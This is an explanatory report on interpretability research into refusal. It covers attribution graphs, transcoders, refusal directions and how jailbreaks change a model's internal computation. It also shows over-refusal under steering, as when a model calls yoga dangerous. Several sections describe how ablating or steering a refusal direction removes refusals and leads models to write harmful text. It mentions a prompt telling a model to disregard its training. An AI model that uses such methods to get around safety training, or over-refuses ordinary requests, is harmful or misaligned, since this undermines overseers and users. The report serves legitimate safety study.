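# Comparing how language models reach refusals and harmful answers with internal computation graphs

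## Refusals, harmful answers and the graphs that trace them

Companies that deploy large language models train them to decline some requests. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Harmful compliance is a response that gives some or all of the harmful help requested. Even after this training, models sometimes give help that their developers meant them to withhold, and sometimes refuse ordinary requests. Users have also found jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model complies with a request it would normally refuse.

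A request that a chatbot answers and one that it refuses can look much alike. Suppose one person asks how to open a lock after losing the key, and another asks how to open the lock of a neighbour who is on holiday. The chatbot helps the first person and refuses the second. The model used the same weights, its fixed numbers, to process both messages, so the two calculations diverged at some point. Sending the chatbot many reworded versions would show which words matter, but not what those words changed inside the model.

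Since 2025, researchers have been able to draw part of the computation behind a model's output as an attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt and one piece of output. Most of its nodes are units that represent recognisable concepts, and its edges are estimates of how much each node contributes to the next. A researcher can compare the graph for a refused request with the graph for an answered one to look for where the two computations diverge.

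### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A model has a stack of about a dozen to over a hundred layers, each normally with an attention part and an MLP part.

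Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, called the attention pattern, and copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The values between the two multiplications are the neurons.

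After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase such as "I can't", so much of the difference between refusing and answering is visible in the logits for the first few tokens of the reply.

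In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After this stage, it will continue a request for a weapon about as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then begin safety training by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. Usually they next have people or another model rate its responses, and adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Safety training changes the same weights that handle grammar and geography, without adding an explicit rule or a separate refusal module. It keeps whatever internal arrangement happens to earn good ratings. Nobody designed that arrangement, so researchers have to look for it. They have found a refusal direction, which is a direction in the residual stream that influences whether the model refuses. It is usually calculated as the difference between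 the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

### Neurons, features and transcoders

Most researchers have seen neurons, the obvious choice for a graph's nodes, as problematic because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add the practical problem that neurons are rarely at exactly zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is actively firing.

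Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit of that activity that is usually inactive and often stands for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word, a topic, or a tendency to produce a certain token next. The second network has far more features than there are entries in the original vector, often 32 times as many, and training discourages it from activating more than a few at once. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which output tokens it makes more likely. The label is an interpretation and may describe the feature poorly.

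For tracing steps, the useful kind of second network is a transcoder, which receives what an MLP receives and learns to predict what the MLP puts out. It stands in for the computation, where the older sparse autoencoder only re-describes a state. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form:

```
f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec · f + b_dec
```

Here x is the vector entering the MLP, f is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the estimate of the MLP's output. The function σ sets small values to zero. Each feature's row of W_enc is the pattern it responds to, and its column of W_dec is the vector it adds to ŷ when active. Training shrinks the squared distance between ŷ and the MLP's true output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion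 parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic scaled the idea up using cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, which makes the graphs shorter. On a prompt whose answer is the country that goes with Copenhagen, an ordinary layer-by-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, each amplifying the one before. The cross-layer version combined them into features at layer 1. But if the original model amplifies "Copenhagen" step by step, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

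Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which only roughly matches the original when run by itself. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 of them were active on an average token, and the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

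Researchers now disagree about whether circuit tracing needs sparse autoencoder features or can use neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits on neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a password-cracking tool called John and the author of the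 fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated as inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The case for neuron graphs is weaker on size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions nearly intact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A neuron graph avoids the transcoder and its errors, but for a large model it may have far more nodes to read. Most published graphs of refusals still use transcoder features.

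### Building an attribution graph

The software first runs the original model on the prompt as usual and records everything. It then holds fixed the recorded attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep the model's vectors at a manageable size. With these fixed and transcoder features in place of the MLPs, the only operations between one feature and the next are multiplication by constants and addition. One feature's influence on another's input is therefore linear, and a researcher can divide it up exactly.

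When attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention went there. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph attributed the answer "B" to features for tokens following "(b)" but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. This omission could matter for refusals when the deciding step is which part of a request the model attends to.

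At every layer and token position, the software subtracts the transcoder's estimate from the MLP's true output and keeps the remainder as an error node, which represents the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Adding the remainders back yields a local replacement model, whose outputs match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the remainders are specific to that input. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label them, so they sometimes hide how the model reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, which it refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers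 could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

The graph now has its nodes: the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

```
A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)
```

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the connection weight. The weight measures how well the vector that the source writes lines up with the pattern that the target responds to, added up over every route between them, whether straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. Take some invented numbers. If a source has activation 6 and its connection weight to the target is 0.5, the edge is 3. If the target's other incoming edges are 2 and −1, its total input is 4, and it becomes active if 4 exceeds its threshold. A negative edge means that the source holds the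 target down. For error nodes and input tokens, which have no activation to multiply by, the software uses the vector itself.

To build a graph, the researcher chooses an output token as the endpoint and works backwards from its logit. For a refusal, that token might be the first word of "I can't". The software that Hanna and colleagues describe also allows the endpoint to be the difference between two logits. This is often the more natural choice for refusals, since the question is why the model produced one opening rather than another.

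The raw result is unreadable, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning cuts it down. The software takes the absolute size of each edge and rescales the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, that sum is

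```
B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

With the default settings, the software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. On one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

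Researchers then have to interpret the graph. Several nodes often have the same role on a given prompt. In a different acronym prompt, about an invented National Digital Analytics Group, the word "Digital" activated three features for different spellings and contexts of the word, but only its first letter mattered. Researchers merge such nodes by hand into supernodes and name them. The result is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. The merging depends on judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

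Newer methods automate some of the work of interpreting these graphs. *ADAG* (2026) clusters neurons into supernodes and describes them in words without human help, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label and group features. The second method was tested on only one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores each feature's layer and token, which a human reader would normally use.

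### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example of such a graph is unrelated to safety. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) graphs the computation and finds the two steps, along with some shortcut reasoning. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. Both routes meet in features that promote "Austin".

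The graph describes the local replacement model. Error nodes make that model's output match the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way inside. The graph remains a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it by intervening in that model.

One way to intervene in a model's run is ablation, which means removing a feature, direction or connection to see what changes. Patching means replacing internal values in one run with those recorded in another. Steering means adding to or subtracting from a feature or direction during a run to change the model's behaviour. These methods overlap in practice. For example, what a paper describes as switching a feature off may involve pushing its value well below zero.

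Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring anything, then set each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and everything downstream of them but left the "say a capital" group mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" group but not the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

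For a better test, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the California features in its graph. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if the Texas features played no part in the answer.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. Across layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. These large interventions show that the model's answer depends on a representation of the state, but they provide less evidence about how much the Texas features affect the answer at their natural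 strength.

### An open library for circuit tracing

Claude's weights are private, so at first only Anthropic could make such graphs of it. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that participants in its fellowship programme built with the group Decode Research. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the first uses, on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The library computes a graph from a single prompt, displays it for labelling and grouping, and lets the user change feature values and rerun the model. Smaller models run in a free online notebook, and the website Neuronpedia offers a version that needs no programming.

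By November 2025 the *circuit-tracer* library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion. The documentation for version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model and for Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. The largest commercial systems are still much larger. Long prompts are also harder to trace, because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. By default the library traces back from no more than 7,500 feature nodes, and a long jailbreak prompt will reach that limit much sooner than a single factual sentence.

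What a researcher can trace depends mostly on which transcoders already exist. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a model of 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for a model of 9 billion. Google's release of Gemma Scope 2 therefore widened what researchers could trace. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, though only the two smallest have cross-layer transcoders, and it includes versions adapted to the chat-tuned models, which are the ones that refuse. Google DeepMind (2025) named jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms among the behaviours it hoped people would study with the release. A month earlier, Hanna and colleagues had noted that, beyond case studies, nobody had yet used circuits to study either systematically.

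## How to make two graphs comparable

An attribution graph shows what led a model to produce one token after one prompt. But when a model has answered a harmful request, a researcher usually wants to know why it did not refuse. Nanda and Lindsey list this among the field's open problems in a review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations.

A graph contains only features that were active, so it can leave out features whose inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem while studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts. The model has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names switch them off. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by pairing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael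 Batkin and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The graph of a harmful answer likewise leaves out inactive refusal features, and a second graph, of a refusal, can supply them. The meaning of the comparison depends on how the researcher pairs the prompts, picks the token to explain, matches the nodes and chooses a control.

### Choosing the pair

A matched pair is two prompts or runs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the factor under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the choice of pair matters with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in values from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language, and patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. Patching does not find components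 that represent what the two prompts have in common. For example, comparing prompts about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led will find components that distinguish the two politicians, but none that represent that the answer should be a country.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measured how much the choice of second prompt can change the result. Zhang and Nanda asked GPT-2 XL factual questions and made the second prompt either by adding random noise to the vectors for the key words or by swapping those words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise made a group of MLP layers stand out as important, with a peak two to five times as high as the swap produced. On another task, the two methods picked out different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend the swap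 because noise seems to put the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. The swap is hard to use with jailbreaks, which are often much longer than the plain request.

Studies of refusal use four contrasts. The most common compares a harmful request with a harmless one, like the two requests about locks at the start of this report. It picks out features that respond to harmfulness, but the model usually refuses only the harmful request, so features that detect harm and features that produce a refusal change together. Topic and wording also change unless the two requests are closely matched. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) paired a request to explain photosynthesis with an instruction to disregard training. The graphs for these two prompts would probably differ even in a model with no safety training.

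Comparing a refused harmful request with an answered one most directly addresses why safety training fails, because the harmfulness stays roughly constant while the outcome changes. The answered prompt is usually a jailbreak version of the refused one, and the jailbreak wording activates its own features, such as those for role play or odd spelling. Many of these may have nothing to do with why the model didn't refuse. The outcome also doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. A researcher can avoid the jailbreak wording by comparing two plainly worded harmful requests, but then the topic differs.

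A researcher can rule out differences in wording and topic by running the same prompt twice and intervening in one of the runs, for example by steering against the refusal direction. Any difference between the runs must then come from the intervention. But the intervention may work through a route that the model does not normally use. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, warn against mistaking a circuit that carries a steering effect for the circuit that normally produces the behaviour. They also ran the steered and unsteered model on the same partial responses, because separate responses soon diverge and a position-by-position comparison would then match unrelated words. They kept only the positions where the two preferred different next tokens.

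The last contrast needs only one prompt and one run, so there is no second prompt to match and no difference in wording to control for. The researcher picks two possible next tokens, one that would begin a refusal and one that would begin an answer, and asks what pushed the model towards one over the other. The result covers only one position and only active features, so it cannot reveal a feature that would have caused a refusal had it fired. It also depends on which two tokens the researcher picks. "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I can help with that", and the model might also have begun a refusal with a different token, such as "Sorry".

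### Choosing the token to explain

The first word of the reply is a convenient target because the model produces it before any of its own words can influence the outcome, and because refusals tend to begin in a few stock ways. Targeting only this word also requires building one graph instead of hundreds.

The default settings of the circuit-tracer library are less suited to this purpose. According to its documentation on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. If a refusal opening has a probability of 97%, the graph will not include the alternative. If the two openings are closer in probability, the graph mixes influences on both.

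The user can instead explain the margin, which is the logit of the refusing token minus the logit of the complying one. A feature that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it marks the start of a reply, cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure the most when measures disagree, partly because contributions to logits mostly add up. A component that adds 1 to the margin does so more or less regardless of the other components. By contrast, adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit differences, partly because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the answer.

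A weakness of the margin is that it can rise just because the complying token's score fell. An intervention that only damages the model tends to even out its predictions, so on a prompt the model was about to answer, the damage will look like a move towards refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two tokens' scores separately.

A larger problem is that the first word may not predict the rest of the answer. In one successful jailbreak that Wagle and colleagues report, the model began by describing itself as a responsible and ethical AI, then gave technical content. A graph of its first word would explain that opening rather than the harmful content that followed. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) allows for such cases. It uses a language model to score responses and instructs it to count an initial refusal as compliance if the response later overrides it. But the scoring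 model is given only the first 30 tokens, so it would miss a later reversal.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed the refusal direction from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and tested how much refusal different circuits could bring back. One circuit recovered 71% of the lost refusal score at the first token but only 30% of the lost refusals in complete answers.

Researchers can also trace several words of a response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, builds a graph for each of several selected words and merges the graphs. It does not trace every token because doing so takes a lot of compute and mostly explains function words. The merged graph covers more of the answer than a graph of one word, but it averages over steps that may work differently.

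### An invented example

Suppose a model has a feature for a dangerous topic and a feature for being asked for instructions. Both feed a harmful-request feature, which pushes towards refusing. The topic feature also pushes a little towards complying, since it helps the model talk about the topic. The numbers are made up:

```
input      = 0.6 × topic + 0.8 × request
activation = input − 1.5   (0 if the input is below 1.5)
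margin     = 4 × activation − 1 × topic
```

A positive margin means that the model refuses. On the first prompt, the topic feature has an activation of 2.0 and the request feature has an activation of 1.5. The second prompt is reworded so that it no longer looks like a request for instructions. On this prompt, the topic feature is still at 2.0, but the request feature is at 0. The researcher then gradually restores the request feature on the second prompt.

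| Run | Request feature | Input | Harmful-request feature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | +1.6 |
| Second prompt | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Second prompt, restored to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Second prompt, restored to 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Second prompt, restored to 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The topic feature is equally active on both prompts and adds 2.0 to complying each time, so it doesn't explain why the outcomes differ. They differ because the harmful-request feature fired on the first prompt but not on the second. Since it never fired on the second prompt, it is absent from that graph, and would be even if the graph explained the margin instead of a single token. A researcher who had only the second graph would see the topic feature pushing towards an answer and might conclude that the topic caused the model to comply. The researcher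 can see that the harmful-request feature is missing only by comparing the two graphs.

The table also shows how a weak intervention can miss a real cause. Restoring the request feature to 0.75, half its original strength, moves the margin by 1.2, but the model still complies. It refuses only when the feature is restored above 1.0. A researcher who recorded only whether the model refused at 0.75 would conclude that the request feature did not matter. At 0.25, even the margin does not change, because the harmful-request feature is still below its threshold.

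The result also depends on whether the test removes inputs or restores them. If the second prompt had lacked both the topic and the request, restoring either one alone would give an input of only 1.2 and leave the harmful-request feature inactive. But removing either one from the first prompt would turn the feature off. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an AND gate, where removing inputs finds both causes but restoring them one at a time finds neither. With an OR gate, where either input is enough, restoring inputs one at a time finds both causes but removing them one at a time finds neither. Real models contain something like OR gates, since some attention heads partly compensate when a researcher disables another.

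### Matching the nodes

Researchers need a rule for when two nodes count as the same before they can say that a feature is in one graph and missing from the other. Under the strictest rule, two nodes match only if they represent the same feature in the same layer at the same token position. *Risk and Refusal* can use this rule because its graphs for one response all come from the same text, cut off at different points. Token positions rarely match between two prompts with different wording, since the twelfth token of one may correspond to the thirtieth of the other or to none at all.

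Ignoring position only partly solves the problem, because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders had even more specific features. Two refusals could therefore use different features for what a person would call the same step, and an exact comparison would show a difference that may not matter.

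Looser matching rules also introduce errors. Wagle and colleagues match nodes by the cosine similarity of their activations and discard matches below 0.5, so the number of features that seem to appear or vanish depends partly on that threshold. Matching by label is easier to read, but errors in the labels lead to errors in the matches. When *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* searched labels for a given concept, "University" wrongly matched "University of Budapest", while "Portuguese" failed to match "Portugal", and the researchers had to correct such cases by hand. Labels for refusal features are likely to be worse, because Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes labelling features for adding two numbers, even though they could check every possible input, and expected more trouble with the nuances of refusal.

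Even a correct match can mislead, since pruning may have removed a node whose feature was active. Before concluding that a feature was inactive, a researcher has to look up its activation in the full run.

Attention also makes edges harder to compare. Each graph uses the attention patterns of its own prompt, so an edge can be weaker in one graph because the model attended to a different word, and neither graph will show why the model's attention differed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) describes a method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding the explanation to the graph.

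### Choosing a control

Researchers often use strong interventions because weak ones can miss real causes. On the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, reversing the sign of a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues saw a larger effect when they set the feature to −5 times its normal value. They suspect such strong interventions are necessary because their features capture only part of each mechanism. But a large enough intervention in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a real cause unless the researcher knows what an arbitrary intervention of the same size would have done.

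Researchers can answer that question with a random control. *Risk and Refusal* gave two models 100 harmful instructions and counted stock refusal phrases in the replies. One model refused 95% of the instructions normally, 12% after the researchers ablated its refusal direction, and 94% when they instead ablated a random direction of matching size. The corresponding figures for the other model were 87%, 2% and 89%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used random controls for connections. Ablating 3,000 selected connections lowered the refusal score at the first token from 4.9 to −9.7, whereas ablating three random sets of connections left it between 4.55 and 4.70.

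These controls rule out general damage to the model, but they are weak tests because a random direction is unlikely to align with anything the model uses. A harder test would use a feature that is strongly active on the same prompt but seems unrelated to harm. Comparing graphs also requires a baseline, because two refused requests that differ only in phrasing will produce somewhat different graphs. A difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this variation.

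## A single direction for refusal and the evidence for more structure

One of the first detailed findings about how a chat model refuses came from matched pairs of requests. Researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, how to make 16 dangerous objects and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie or a teddy bear. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", then ran the model on harmless requests while patching in values from its runs on harmful ones.

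Patching the name of the object in the early layers shifted the model towards refusing, as expected. Patching a formatting token after the request had the same effect, which is more surprising because that token is identical in every prompt. Most of the effect at that token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Patching only six heads made the model object to explaining how to make a pie, though an explicit refusal required doubling the heads' output. The model still wrote about pies, so the patch had changed whether it treated the request as harmful without changing the topic it responded to.

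In the reverse test, the researchers damped the same six heads on harmful requests, and the model still refused. The heads were therefore not necessary for refusal, although they were sufficient. The researchers also computed a vector by averaging the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this vector caused refusals and subtracting it suppressed them, so it seemed to control refusal.

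### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a vector in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, and at each formatting token after the request, they calculated

```
r = (mean vector over 128 harmful requests) − (mean vector over 128 harmless requests)
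```

This gave many candidates for each model. They tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and few or none of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction, which means removing each residual-stream vector's component along it, lowered refusal rates and led the models to write harmful text. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, writing that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

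Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later researchers have repeated the basic result in other models, and many use this direction as a starting point, but they have revised the claim that there is only one. Subtracting one average from another gives only one vector per layer and token, so the method could not have found several directions at once. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests also leaves open whether the direction represents harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

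### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged.

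The optimised directions had fewer side effects than the averaged one. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 with the averaged direction ablated and 51.4 with the optimised one ablated. The averaged direction therefore probably includes some things that have little to do with refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of directions that all control refusal. Mixing two perpendicular vectors in any non-negative amounts fills a wedge, and mixing more vectors fills a cone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as dimensions were added, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

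A cone does not by itself show that a model has several mechanisms, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one, the averaged one also became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still affected refusal more than random vectors, although each new one was weaker than the last. In the small Gemma model, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the averaged direction. Ablating several averaged directions from different layers gave no such gain.

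This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses them all. An optimiser that searches thousands of dimensions for a vector that changes the output may find one that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that changing the prompt alone could weaken one of the independent directions. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which came from models steered with the original averaged direction, and that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

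In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) kept the averaging method but varied the reason for refusing. They calculated directions for eleven sets of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled directions for vague or impossible requests.

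Steering along any of the eleven directions nonetheless had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of that half and 93% to 100% of the other half, depending on the direction. The style of the refusals did change. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it was not human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced brief statements that it was confused. Strong steering would hide many differences between directions because the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off at lower strengths.

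The ablation results are less clear. The paper's text says that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper showing that it reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals across a pool of all the prompt types, depending on the model. Ablating a direction averaged over all eleven sets reversed 70% to 87%, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal have much in common.

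### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak could interfere with either one. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. They also found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

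Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division among features. They studied Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), using seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused. For each category, they looked for features close to the refusal direction that also had a large estimated effect on the first word of the reply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category.

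In all seven categories, suppressing these shared features weakened refusal more than suppressing the features specific to that category did. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had very little effect. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific features represent kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs, and act through the shared features, which drive the refusal.

A second test supports this order. When the researchers suppressed the harm features, the later refusal features weakened. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma, compared with 0.05 for random features, and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.19. The probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, while suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 or less. The higher suppression rate for random features in Llama means some of the effect there may come from general disruption.

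In *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) measured the refusal direction at layer 15 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then worked backward to calculate which features at layer 5 would change it most. They used three prompts that the model answered but came close to refusing: one about hugging a person, one about an experiment with a new bacterium, and one about getting a client to pay for a service.

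The most influential features matched the most harmful interpretation of each prompt. They included sexual content and domination for the hugging prompt, death and infectious disease for the experiment prompt, and scams for the payment prompt. Adding one of these features while the model processed the prompt could make it refuse and cite the corresponding danger. With the infectious disease feature added, for example, the model mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Features for greetings and friendly gestures worked against refusal on the hugging prompt.

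The experiment shows how particular kinds of harm can feed a common refusal signal, but not how often they do. Lee, Breck and Arditi wrote the three prompts by hand and, in a reply to a reader, described them as "very cherry-picked". They expect the method to produce less readable features for prompts far from the border. They also added features that the prompts did not strongly activate, which shows that an infectious disease feature can trigger a refusal, but not that it causes the model's normal refusals.

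### The search for a circuit

These studies suggest a simple sequence in which harm features activate a refusal signal, which later layers turn into words. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan tried to find the components behind each step. Tan wrote this undated project report as an application to MATS, a research mentoring programme. It probably dates from the second half of 2024, since it builds on the June 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. The model has 18 layers and 2 billion parameters, and Tan used three pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business.

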